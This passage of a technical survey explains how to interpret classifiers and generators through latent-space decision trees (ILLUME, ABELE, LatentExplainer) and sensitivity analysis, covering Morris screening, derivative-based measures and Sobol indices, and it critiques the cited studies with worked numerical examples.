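After the first round of training, the model generates more training data. It chooses values for the variables that the mask selects for a classifier, combines each choice with many random values of the other variables, and decodes the results into images. The classifier labels these images, and training continues on them with the same loss. The images also test the mask. If the label changes while the selected variables stay fixed, either the mask has left out something that affects the label or the decoder has changed more of the image than it should.

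Pan and colleagues tested the method on Triple-MNIST, in which each image shows three handwritten digits. They used six latent variables, four classifiers and numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 5.

| What the classifier predicts | Variables selected | Tree depth | Nodes | Accuracy before extra data | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
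| Last two digits equal | 2 | 4 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 5 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The mask selected as many variables as each task required. Whether a number is odd, for example, depends only on its last digit. To learn what each variable represented, the researchers changed one at a time and looked at the decoded images. One variable controlled the second digit and another controlled the third, and the mask had selected exactly these two for the task of checking whether the last two digits were equal.

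The tree for the sum was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, which Pan and colleagues attribute to its ten possible answers. They also froze the trained model and added two new classifiers, training only new mask entries and new trees. The new classifiers were 92.0 and 67.0 percent accurate.

Pan and colleagues report that one of their trees gave two rules for the same situation. The last two digits can be equal in three ways, and the tree for that task correctly covered all three, but it assigned two separate regions of the latent space to the case where both digits are 5. They attribute this to inconsistent initialisation, meaning the random values from which a soft tree starts training, and leave the problem to future work. Their explanation implies that another training run could give different rules for the same classifier.

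Triple-MNIST is also an unusually favourable test. The images differ mainly in three digits, and every classification task concerns those digits, so training favours latent variables that match them. Joint training also creates a risk that the encoder will store a classifier's answer directly in one latent variable. A tree with a single test would then match the classifier well but explain very little. The first-digit task comes close to this, because the classifier predicts the first digit and the explanation is that a latent variable represents the first digit.

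### Turning latent rules back into named inputs

When the inputs already have names, such as age and income, the analyst can avoid unreadable latent rules by building the tree on those inputs. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, used the autoencoder only to measure distance. Their method generates 10,000 random points, selects those whose latent vectors are closest to that of the case being explained, and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then trains the local tree on the selected points, using their original inputs.

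The tree was somewhat less faithful than a linear model fitted in the same way. On data about liver patients, it matched the classifier on at most 82 percent of the test cases, compared with 95 percent for the linear model. On census data and film reviews, the two were within about one percentage point of each other.

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, kept the tree in the latent space and translated its rules. Their method, ILLUME, explains classifiers of tabular data. A neural network called a meta-encoder reads a case x and returns a set of weights W(x) for that case alone. Each latent variable is then a weighted sum of the original inputs,

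z_r = sum over inputs j of W_jr(x)·x_j.

A single tree over these variables serves all cases. Because the weights for a given case are known, a test on z_r becomes a condition on named inputs. Suppose that for a 30-year-old loan applicant with an income of 40,000,

z₁ = 0.04·(income in thousands) − 0.05·age = 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1,

and that the applicant's path contains the test z₁ ≤ 0.5. The translated rule is 0.04·income − 0.05·age ≤ 0.5.

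ILLUME also converts such rules into a separate limit for each input, which is easier to read. With age fixed at 30, income can rise to 50,000, and with income fixed at 40,000, age can fall to 22, so the simplified rule is "income at most 50,000 and age at least 22". But an applicant who is 22 and earns 50,000 satisfies both limits and has z₁ = 0.9, which fails the original test. Each limit is calculated with the other input held fixed, so the simplified rule can be wrong when both change. The weights also change from case to case, so even the original rule is reliable only for inputs close to the applicant's.

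Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 real datasets. They scored faithfulness by whether cases with similar predictions received similar explanations, with 1 as the best score. ILLUME's rules averaged 0.658, compared with 0.605 for a single tree over the original inputs and 0.500 for LORE. On synthetic classifiers with known rules, the tree over the original inputs recovered the rules best, which the researchers expected because the rules came from such trees.

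In those synthetic tests, ILLUME's latent tree matched the classifier's label in only 70 to 74 percent of cases. When the tree is wrong, the program finds the nearest correctly predicted case with the same label and returns that case's explanation. The paper calls this "perfect fidelity", but it means that more than a quarter of the synthetic cases receive a rule made for a different case.

The translation works only if the reader understands the inputs. A weighted sum of pixels is no easier to understand than a latent variable. Piaggesi and colleagues limit the method to inputs with clear labels.

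### What CVAEs add

*Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space* (Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues, 2022) uses a CVAE conditioned on a classifier's predictions to draw a map of the classifier's decisions. The CVAE has two latent variables, so every case is a point on a plane. The user selects two groups of points and compares their original features to find out what separates them, a role that the tree fills in ABELE.

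They demonstrated the tool on data from 1,310 Titanic passengers and a classifier that predicts who survived. Most of the predicted deaths lay in the lower right of the map. Raising the value of the feature "Title" for one passenger moved that passenger's point from a group of mostly predicted deaths to one of mostly predicted survivors.

To show why a passenger has a certain position, the tool uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The SHAP scores here explain where the encoder places the passenger rather than what the classifier predicts. Sex had a low score, so Bodria and colleagues conclude that the model distinguishes the points by title alone. That conclusion holds for the map, but it does not show that the classifier ignores sex, particularly as the paper reports that sex and title are correlated in these data.

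A CVAE can also supply samples to a local surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) describes making LIME more faithful by either replacing its linear model with a more flexible one or improving the samples used to fit the model. In *Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME*, Yasui and Sato (2025) took the second approach and replaced only the sampling step with a CVAE. A generative model trained on real cases can preserve relations between inputs that independent random changes would break. This can also help against systems built to deceive an explanation method.

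Yasui and Sato report that their method has better local fidelity and interpretability than existing methods in classification tasks. It also did well on stability, noise resistance and running time, though not as well as methods designed for each of those purposes. The explanation still refers to the original inputs, so users don't have to interpret the CVAE's latent variables.

Some studies use a CVAE and tree-based explanations side by side without connecting them. In *Deep generative modeling for AI-guided inverse design of perovskite photovoltaic devices*, Khan, Sultan and colleagues (2026) trained a CVAE on 49,998 simulated solar cells to propose designs with a requested performance. They also trained XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees, to predict a cell's efficiency from its design. They used SHAP to identify the most important design features, mainly electrical resistance and defects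 at the boundaries between crystal grains.

These scores explain the efficiency predictor, but not why the CVAE proposes one design rather than another or how its latent variables affect the result. The paper notes that the ten highest-ranked proposals had low resistance and no such defects, and presents this as an independent rediscovery of good design. The ranking came from a group of three predictors that included the one being explained, so this is weaker evidence than an independent rediscovery would be.

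### Applying the method to a generator

The analyst can explain the CVAE itself, or any other generator with a manageable number of latent variables, by querying it as in the earlier sections but recording z along with c. The analyst draws c from a chosen distribution and z from the generator's usual distribution, generates an output for each pair, computes y, and fits the tree on c and z. For each leaf, the analyst draws new pairs that pass every test on the path to that leaf and generates examples from them.

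For the solar-cell CVAE, the inputs would be the four performance targets and 32 latent variables, and y could be the thickness of the light-absorbing layer in the proposed design. The tree would then describe how the CVAE sets that thickness.

This procedure needs no separate autoencoder, because the generator already turns latent values into outputs. The examples for each leaf therefore have no reconstruction error. If the analyst uses a fast copy of the generator instead, the copy's errors add to the tree's, as described in the previous section.

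Including z also removes the limit that a system's randomness places on the fit of a tree over c alone. In the three-switch example, y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z, the complete tree over the switches has eight leaves and an R² of 0.83 on single runs. Adding the test "z is above 0" to the end of each path gives the tree 16 leaves. The average of z is 0.80 when z is above 0 and −0.80 otherwise, so the test removes 0.80² = 0.64 of the noise variance of 1. R² rises to (5 + 0.64)/6 = 0.94, and more tests on z would bring it closer to 1.

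The analyst must be able to read or set z. Many image generators let users choose a random seed, which makes a run repeatable, but the seed is an arbitrary number from which the program computes the noise, so a decision-tree test such as "the seed is above 5,000" would be meaningless.

Diffusion models have too many noise values for this approach, but the analyst can still use some information from z. One option is to find a few directions in the latent space that have visible effects and use the position along each one as an input to the tree. Another is to train an encoder on the finished pictures and use its latent variables as inputs. However, these variables describe the output, so the tree would not show which prompt or noise produced it.

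### When a latent variable has no clear meaning

A tree over latent variables can be small and faithful and still be impossible to read. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, applied ABELE to a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight types. Their autoencoder had 256 latent variables. For an image that the network had labelled as an ordinary mole, the tree gave this rule:

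z₇ > −1.01, z₉₉ ≤ 0.07, z₂₂₅ > −0.75, z₂₅₅ ≤ −0.02, z₂₃₈ > 0.15 and z₁₃₇ ≤ −0.14.

If z₇ is −1.01 or lower, the label changes to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The rule has only six tests, but none of them refers to colour, size or the shape of the border. Metta and colleagues write that the rule "provides no accessible information to the human", and their interface shows the doctor pictures instead.

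The pictures solve part of the problem, because a counterexemplar that differs from the original only in z₇ shows what that variable does to this lesion. The exemplars are harder to interpret. They may also differ in the 250 variables that the rule does not mention, so the viewer has to guess what they have in common. The pictures were also least accurate where data were scarce, with a reconstruction error of 0.24 for the rarest type of lesion and 0.08 for the most common. The paper reports no test of whether the pictures help doctors, though the researchers were planning an evaluation.

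Latent variables often lack a clear meaning because training does not require one. For example, if a GAN has two standard normal latent variables, rotating the axes of the latent space by 45 degrees and adjusting the generator to match leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. Training on the pictures alone therefore cannot favour one set of axes over the other, but the choice makes a large difference to a decision tree.

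Suppose a picture is bright whenever z₁ + z₂ is above 0. With rotated axes, one variable corresponds to this sum, and a single test predicts brightness perfectly. With the original axes, the test "z₁ is above 0" is right 75 percent of the time. Adding the test "z₂ is above 0" to both branches does not improve this, because when the two variables have opposite signs, the picture is equally likely to be bright or dark. An ordinary tree needs many tests to approximate the diagonal boundary. A large latent tree may therefore reflect a poor choice of axes rather than complicated behaviour.

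Using fewer latent variables makes it easier to inspect them all, but it can make the generator worse. Khan and colleagues tried their solar-cell CVAE with 8 latent variables instead of 32. At most 1 percent of the 8-variable version's designs reached a demanding efficiency target, compared with 11 to 12 percent for versions with 16 or more, although its validation loss was competitive. Metta and colleagues also rejected small latent spaces because the reconstructed lesions were too blurred and too similar.

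The alternative is to test each variable that the tree uses. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) automates such tests for generators, including VAEs and diffusion models. It changes one latent variable step by step and decodes the results into a row of images. If the model's variables are supposed to be independent, it makes a second row with different values for the other variables. It then prompts GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, to describe the change common to the rows, or to answer "No clear explanation" if there is none.

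The program repeats the question n times and computes the average similarity between the answers,

certainty = average of sim(r_i, r_j) over all pairs of different answers r_i and r_j.

If the certainty is below a chosen threshold, the program reports that the variable has no clear explanation. Otherwise it returns the answer that is most similar to the rest.

The second row matters because a variable might widen the smile in young faces and darken the background in pictures of old ones, and a single row would show only one of these effects. High certainty means only that the language model describes the images consistently, and it could make the same mistake every time. To check a description such as "smile", the analyst can generate new images with high and low values of the variable and ask people who have not seen the values to sort the images by how much the person is smiling. If their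 sorting does not separate the high values from the low ones, a rule that uses the variable should not call it "smile", however well the tree matches the generator.

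## Sensitivity from derivatives and single-input changes

The simplest way to measure how strongly an input affects the summary output y is to change that input, hold the others fixed and record the change in y. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review from investment valuation, this is also the most common method and the only kind of sensitivity analysis that most non-specialists know.

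### One change from one baseline

The analyst runs the system at a baseline condition, then once more for each of the d inputs with only that input changed, which takes d + 1 runs. In the three-switch example, y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z, the baseline output is 3 if all three switches start at +1 and the noise is averaged out. Flipping c1 lowers the output by 4, and flipping c2 or c3 lowers it by 2. The method therefore detects c2 and c3, which a greedy tree can miss.

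These changes hold only for that baseline. If c3 is −1, flipping c2 from +1 to −1 raises the output by 2. The changes are also not additive, since flipping c2 and c3 together leaves the output at 3. Changing one input at a time can miss a joint effect almost entirely. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows this with a small model of medical diagnosis. Raising the probability that one of two tests is positive hardly changes the probability of disease, but raising both probabilities increases it steeply.

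Single-input changes from one baseline also explore only a tiny fraction of the input space, as *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) points out. With three switches they cover four of the eight settings, but with forty switches they cover 41 of about a trillion. This does not matter for a linear model, because each input has the same effect everywhere. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) criticises published studies for relying on single-input changes when only a small proportion of models are demonstrably linear.

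Changing one input at a time remains an option when a system has too many inputs for other methods. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated variance shares for a diabetes classifier with eight inputs, but found this impractical for VGG-16, a much larger image classifier. For VGG-16, they changed one pixel value at a time and measured how much the overall size of the activations in each block changed. The first block responded differently to red, green and blue, while the fourth responded similarly to all three, which suggests that the network processes colour early. They concede that the resulting maps support few firm conclusions. Their measure is also limited, because activations can change a great deal while their overall size stays the same.

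### Morris screening

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed repeating single changes from many random baselines:

1. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, and allow only a few evenly spaced levels.
2. Choose a random starting point on this grid and run the system.
3. Change the inputs one after another by a fixed step Δ, running the system after each change and keeping the change.
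4. Repeat from R random starting points.

Each pass takes d + 1 runs and yields one "elementary effect" for every input,

E_j = [y(after adding Δ to input j) − y(before)] / Δ,

so the total cost is R·(d + 1) runs. The analyst then computes μ*, the average absolute value of an input's effects, and σ, their standard deviation. A large μ* means that the input has a strong influence. A large σ means that its effect depends on the baseline, because the response is curved or because the input interacts with others. For the three switches, with the noise averaged out and the original scale from −1 to +1 (so that Δ = 2), the results are:

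| Switch | Elementary effects | Plain average | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Always 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c2 | 1 if c3 = +1, −1 if c3 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c3 | 1 if c2 = +1, −1 if c2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average, which Morris originally used, misses c2 and c3 because their positive and negative effects cancel. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, credit Campolongo and colleagues with introducing μ* in a 2007 revision to prevent this cancellation.

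In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) applied the method to a simple flood model with eight inputs, using five passes and 45 runs. Five inputs affected the height by which the river overtops a dyke, and σ was much smaller than μ* for each, so their effects were close to linear. Four inputs had strong effects on a second output, the cost of the dyke and any flood damage, and these effects were non-linear or involved interactions. The width of the river, the length of the stretch and the upstream water level affected neither output, so they fixed all three before applying methods that need more runs.

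*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Morris screening when the analyst cannot run the model enough times to train an emulator. The method's main limitation is that curvature and interaction both increase σ, so σ cannot be used to tell them apart. Because the step is large, the method also misses changes within it, such as an output that rises and falls again between two levels.

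*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) compares Morris results for a simulator of human physiology with SHAP scores from a tree-based surrogate. The two methods largely agreed on the three most important inputs for each output. The surrogate learned from data generated for the Morris analysis, so neither result independently confirms the other.

### Derivatives and automatic differentiation

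As the step shrinks towards zero, the elementary effect approaches the derivative ∂y/∂c_j. The analyst can estimate each derivative from two nearby runs, and estimating the derivatives for all d inputs again takes d + 1 runs.

Automatic differentiation avoids this computation if the analyst has access to the program that computes y. The computer records every elementary operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, as it calculates y. It then works backwards through the record, combining the derivatives of these operations by the chain rule. Kucherenko and Iooss report that this gives the derivatives for all inputs with no more than four to six times the computation of one run, however many inputs there are. Software for neural networks includes automatic differentiation because training requires it. To explain a generator this way, the analyst needs a differentiable scoring program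 as well as a differentiable generator.

A derivative still describes only one point. Suppose that y = u², where the input u is uniform between −1 and 1. Although u determines y completely, the derivative 2u is zero at the midpoint. Its average over the whole range is also zero, because negative slopes on the left cancel positive slopes on the right. Even comparing the two ends of the range gives 1 − 1 = 0. Squaring the derivative before averaging prevents the cancellation:

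average of (2u)² = 4 · (average of u²) = 4/3.

The general form is the mean squared derivative,

ν_j = average of (∂y/∂c_j)²,

over inputs drawn from their distributions. The analyst estimates it by drawing N random points, computing the derivative at each and averaging the squares. Unlike a derivative at a baseline, ν_j is a global measure.

### A bound on the total index

Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that the mean squared derivative limits the total index, the share of Var(y) that involves an input alone or in combination with others. If the inputs are independent and input j is uniform between 0 and 1, then

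total index of j ≤ ν_j / (π² · Var(y)).

For an input that is uniform between a and b, the right-hand side is multiplied by (b − a)². For a normally distributed input, the input's variance replaces 1/π².

The proof separates y into a part that does not depend on input j and a remainder r that averages to zero over input j, so r has the same derivative as y with respect to that input. A function that averages to zero between 0 and 1 cannot be large unless it is steep somewhere. By a classical inequality, the average of r² is at most 1/π² times the average of the squared derivative of r. Averaging over the other inputs turns the average of r² into the variance that involves input j, and dividing by Var(y) gives the bound.

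The bound is mainly used to rule out inputs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) suggest in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* that an analyst can treat an input as unimportant if its bound is below, say, 5 percent. But the sample must be large enough. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that bounds estimated from fewer than 30 points could fall below the true indices.

A large bound does not show that an input is important. For y = u², the variance of y is 4/45, so the bound is (4/π²)·(4/3)/(4/45), or about 6.1, although no index can exceed 1. When y is linear in a uniform input, the bound is only 22 percent too high.

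Sobol’ and Kucherenko also constructed a function of four inputs for which the mean squared derivative gives a misleading ranking. The first two inputs have the same total index, 0.289, but their mean squared derivatives are 1.22 and 3.26. The second input's mean squared derivative is larger than the other three combined because the function contains that input's fifth power, which is steep near the ends of the range.

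Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, compared the bound with estimated total indices for a test function with 20 inputs. Results for six of them show how uneven the bound can be:

| Input | Distribution | Total index | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Uniform | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 3 | Exponential | 0.165 | 7.981 |
| 8 | Uniform | 0.157 | 0.187 |
| 5 | Weibull | 0.055 | 1.526 |
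| 14 | Gumbel | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 11 | Uniform | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The bound correctly rules out inputs 11 and 14, but it would rank input 5 above input 9. Computing the derivatives took 210,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 220,000 needed to estimate the indices once. Lamboni and colleagues used 4.4 million runs for the indices because they repeated the estimate 20 times to measure its error. Larger savings come from automatic differentiation or from needing fewer sample points.

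### The solar-cell study

*Jacobian of Generative Models for Sensitivity Analysis of Photovoltaic Device Processes* (Molamohammadi, Rezaei-Shoshtari and Quitoriano) applies squared derivatives to a CVAE. The study used 20,000 simulated gallium arsenide solar cells, 80 percent of them for training. Each cell has five material variables: the donor doping of the bulk, the acceptor doping of the emitter, the lifetime of charge carriers in the bulk, and the rates at which carriers recombine at the front and rear surfaces. Doping means adding impurities to change how a semiconductor conducts. The simulator calculates a curve of current against voltage for each cell.

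The CVAE learned to reconstruct this curve using four latent variables, with the material variables as the condition. A second network, trained at the same time, received the latent and material variables and predicted the cell's efficiency and its fill factor, a measure of quality that also comes from the curve.

The researchers used automatic differentiation to compute the second network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. They squared the derivatives, averaged them over the data and scaled the scores for each output to sum to 1. For comparison, they calculated Sobol indices, which are variance shares defined in the next section. Both methods ranked bulk donor doping first for efficiency and for fill factor, and the researchers describe the two sets of scores as very similar. They also note that the importance of doping agrees with semiconductor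 theory.

The researchers compared the CVAE's accuracy with that of a plain network that received only the five material variables, and the results were mixed. The table gives mean squared errors on the validation cells, in the paper's units. The weights in the table apply to the Kullback–Leibler term in the CVAE's loss.

| Model | Error for the curve | Error for efficiency and fill factor |
|---|---|---|
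| CVAE, Kullback–Leibler weight 0.01 | 3.825 | 1.452 |
| CVAE, weight 0.1 | 3.748 | 1.529 |
| CVAE, weight 0.5 | 3.746 | 1.478 |
| CVAE, weight 1 | 2.807 | 1.487 |
| Plain network | 36.07 | 0.178 |

The CVAE's error for the curve was about one tenth of the plain network's, but its error for efficiency and fill factor was roughly eight times as large. The paper calls the second result competitive. The curve comparison also favours the CVAE, because its encoder receives the curve its decoder has to reconstruct. The sensitivity analysis concerned efficiency and fill factor, so the plain network would have been the more accurate model to differentiate.

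The latent variables also complicate the scores because they encode the curve, which depends on doping. Doping can therefore affect the predicted efficiency both directly and through the latent variables. A derivative that holds the latent variables fixed measures only the direct effect.

The paper does not state which model the researchers used to calculate the Sobol indices. If it was the same network, the agreement shows that the two measures give similar results for that network, but not that either describes the simulator. The study also covers only one smooth problem with five inputs. The bridge study differentiated a CVAE too, but did not compare its derivatives with variance shares.

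### Where derivatives fail

A derivative requires an input that can change by a small amount, and class labels and words cannot. Assigning numbers to categories does not solve this. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, with an output of 0 in the lower interval and 1 in the upper one. The derivative is zero at every possible input, although the input determines the output, so no derivative-based bound on the input's influence can hold. Similarly, a program can differentiate y with respect to the numerical encoding of a word, but a small step away from the encoding of "night" usually matches no word. The analyst can instead replace one category or word with another and record the change in y, using several baselines.

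Flat responses cause a similar problem. If y is a label, a small change to an input usually doesn't change it, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of an ordinary decision tree's output is also zero almost everywhere. Using the scorer's probability instead of its label can restore a useful derivative, and Morris screening can detect jumps because it takes larger steps.

When the response is jagged, the derivative exaggerates an input's importance. For the tiny ripple 0.01·sin(100·u) discussed earlier, the mean squared derivative is about 0.5, the same as for a straight line with a slope of 0.7. Larger steps also help here, if the analyst does not care about the fine ripples.

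Derivatives for inputs in different units need rescaling before they can be compared. Measuring a girder's height in metres instead of millimetres multiplies the derivative by 1,000 and its square by a million. Analysts usually multiply each derivative by the input's range, standard deviation or baseline value, but which of these they choose can affect the result.

In a model of protein molecules from *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa, 2025), the relative importance of the production and degradation rates depends on how their derivatives are scaled. The baseline rate is 0.1 for production and 1 for degradation. The equation for the average number of molecules implies that the two derivatives are equal in size. Multiplying them by the baseline values makes degradation ten times as important as production, whereas multiplying them by the ranges from the paper's global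 analysis makes it only 1.6 times as important.

Converting every input to a uniform scale from 0 to 1 can also make the bound infinite. If y is the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, each has a total index of 1/2, and the bound for normal inputs is exactly 1/2. Roustant and colleagues show that after conversion, the mean squared derivatives are infinite. Some heavy-tailed inputs have no finite bound even on their original scale. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) addresses this by weighting the squared derivative differently across the input's range.

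Derivatives at a single baseline can also miss interactions. If y = u1·u2, both derivatives are zero when both inputs are zero. Mean squared derivatives show that the inputs matter, but not that they interact. Kucherenko and Iooss describe a measure that detects interactions by averaging the square of ∂²y/∂u1∂u2, the rate at which the effect of one input changes with the other. The measure is zero if the two inputs do not interact.

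For switches, the equivalent takes four runs. With c1 at +1, adding the average outputs for the two settings where c2 and c3 are equal and subtracting those for the two where they differ gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4. The result would be zero if c2 and c3 did not interact.

In *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, Duan and Ökten (2023) add a different term to an input's mean squared derivative. For each other input, they average the product of the two inputs' first derivatives and take half the absolute value, then sum the results. This term is an unreliable test for interactions, although they say it accounts for them. The average product is 1 for y = u1 + u2, which has no interaction, but 0 for y = u1·u2 with independent inputs centred on zero, even though those inputs interact.

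Noise is a particular problem for generators, because dividing the difference between two runs by a small step magnifies it. With a noise variance of 1 and a step of 0.01, the estimated derivative has a standard deviation of about 141. Noise affects Morris screening less because the step is larger, but it still inflates μ*, which averages absolute values that cannot cancel. If every run in the three-switch example had fresh noise, a switch with no effect would have a μ* of about 0.56, compared with 1.05 for c2. Averaging 25 runs at each setting would reduce the 0.56 to 0.11.

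If the analyst can control z, holding it fixed across the two runs removes all the noise from the three-switch example. For a language model, fixing z helps less with derivatives. A small change in the token scores leaves the text the same until another token has the highest sum of score and noise, and then the text changes abruptly. The average of y over many runs can still change smoothly, because the token probabilities do.

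Fixing the noise and averaging over it measure different effects of an input. If y = u·z with standard normal z, the derivative with respect to u in a single run is z, which has a mean square of 1, but the mean output is zero for every u. The input therefore changes individual outputs and their variance, which is u², without changing their mean. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues analyse the sensitivity of both the mean and the variance. An analyst can do the same for a generator by estimating both from repeated runs at each condition.

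## Dividing the variance of the output among the inputs

Variance-based sensitivity analysis calculates what share of the variance of the summary output y comes from each input and each combination of inputs. Calculating these shares, called Sobol indices, requires no derivatives, so the method also works for inputs such as switches, labels and words. The shares depend on the probability distribution the analyst chooses for each input.

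### The Sobol decomposition

Suppose that y depends on d independent inputs u_1 to u_d. The decomposition writes y as a sum of an average, a separate function for each input, a function for each pair of inputs, and so on:

y = f_0 + sum of f_j(u_j) + sum of f_jk(u_j, u_k) + … + f_1…d(u_1, …, u_d).

Here f_0 is the overall average of y. With E[y | u_j] for the average of y over all other inputs when u_j is fixed, the first functions are

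f_j(u_j) = E[y | u_j] − f_0,

f_jk(u_j, u_k) = E[y | u_j, u_k] − f_j(u_j) − f_k(u_k) − f_0.

The function for a larger group is likewise the average of y over the other inputs, with the group's inputs held fixed, minus the functions of all smaller groups within it. There are 2^d terms.

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, gives the property that makes this decomposition unique. Every function averages to zero over each of its own inputs. It follows that the product of two different functions also averages to zero, because at least one of them has an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first gives zero. The variances therefore add up without cross terms:

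Var(y) = sum of V_j + sum of V_jk + … + V_1…d,

where each V is the variance of the function with the same subscript. Dividing by Var(y) gives the indices:

- The first-order index of input j is S_j = V_j / Var(y).
- The interaction index of inputs j and k is S_jk = V_jk / Var(y).
- The total index T_j is the sum of the indices of all groups that contain input j.

The total index of u_j also equals the average of Var(y | all inputs except u_j), divided by Var(y). This is the share of variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* points out that an input's first-order and total indices are equal only if its effect simply adds to that of the other inputs.

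The three-switch system y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z has the form of a Sobol decomposition if we count the noise z as a fourth input. Its three terms have variances of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| c2 | 0 | 0.167 |
| c3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| z | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.833. The remaining 0.167 is the interaction index of c2 and c3. It counts towards the total index of both switches, so the total indices add up to more than 1.

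These figures explain why a greedy tree can miss c2 and c3. The gain from splitting on a two-valued switch at the top of the tree is exactly V_j, which is 4 for c1 and 0 for c2 and c3. The total indices show that c2 and c3 matter, and the first-order indices of 0 show that they do so only in combination. However, the indices give neither the direction of an effect nor the rule behind it. The system y = −2·c1 − c2·c3 + z has the same indices, although its average output at every switch setting is the negative of the original system's. An analyst who has found the interaction can make a tree test c2 and c3 together and read the rule from its leaves.

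### Estimating the indices from runs

A standard procedure estimates all the first-order and total indices from one set of runs:

1. Draw N random settings of all d inputs and store them as the rows of a table A. Draw another N settings independently and store them in a table B.
2. For each input j, make a table C_j by copying A and replacing column j with column j of B.
3. Run the system on every row of A, B and the d tables C_j, which takes N·(d + 2) runs.

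With V for the sample variance of the outputs from A, the estimates are

T_j ≈ average of (y_A − y_Cj)² / (2·V),

S_j ≈ 1 − average of (y_B − y_Cj)² / (2·V),

where each difference compares the same row of two tables. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is its variance. Matching rows of A and C_j differ only in input j, so the first average measures the variance that input j causes when the others are fixed. Matching rows of B and C_j share only input j, so the second average measures the variance that remains when input j is known.

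These formulas are due to Jansen. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested several formulas for the total index while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs and the number of runs, and found Jansen's among the most accurate. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) uses Jansen's formula for total indices, but uses one by Janon and Monod instead of his for first-order indices.

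In the three-switch example with N = 100, the procedure takes 600 runs. The estimated total index of c2 has a standard error of about 0.02. Its first-order index, whose true value is 0, has a standard error of about 0.14, so the estimate can easily be negative. Analysts often measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which recalculates the indices from random resamples of the existing runs. *Dominant ionic currents in rabbit ventricular action potential dynamics* (2025) used 1,000 resamples to obtain 95 percent confidence intervals for a model of heart cells, because repeating the simulations would have taken more computation.

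Estimating the index of every possible group is rarely feasible. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), it takes 2^d·N runs, or about 10^15 for forty switches and N = 1,000. If first-order indices are enough, *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) shows that a rank-based method needs only a single sample of runs, however many inputs there are. Analysts can also treat several inputs as one, as *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) mentions for image classifiers. In a diffusion model, all the noise values can then count as a single input z, which adds only N runs.

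### Three ways to treat the noise

*Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* compares three ways of applying Sobol indices to a random system. It illustrates them with the system y = u1 + u2·z, where u1, u2 and z are independent standard normal numbers. Here u1 shifts the output and u2 changes only its spread, much as a setting might make a generator's outputs more varied without changing their average. The first-order indices are:

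| What the analyst analyses | Index of u1 | Index of u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, with z as an input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean output at each setting | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the output at each setting | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs for one fixed value of z | 1/(1 + z²) | z²/(1 + z²) |

Counting the noise as an input shows how much fixing a given input would reduce the variance of single outputs, on average, and how much of that variance comes from the noise and from its interactions with the conditions. In this system, the interaction between u2 and z accounts for the other half of the variance, so u2 has a total index of 0.5 even though its first-order index is 0.

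Indices of a statistic, such as the mean, the 95 percent quantile or the share of toxic outputs, show which conditions control that statistic. The noise then has no index. The mean of the three-switch system has a variance of 5 across settings, so c1 has an index of 4/5 = 0.8 and the interaction of c2 and c3 has an index of 0.2. Multiplying the first-order indices of the mean by the ceiling on fit from the earlier section on random outputs gives the first-order indices for single outputs. For c1, this is 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.667. The first-order indices therefore rank the conditions in the same order for the mean and for single outputs. The choice of statistic can reverse the ranking, as it does for u1 and u2, or leave no variation to divide among the conditions. For example, the variance of the three-switch output is 1 at every setting, so that variance has no Sobol indices.

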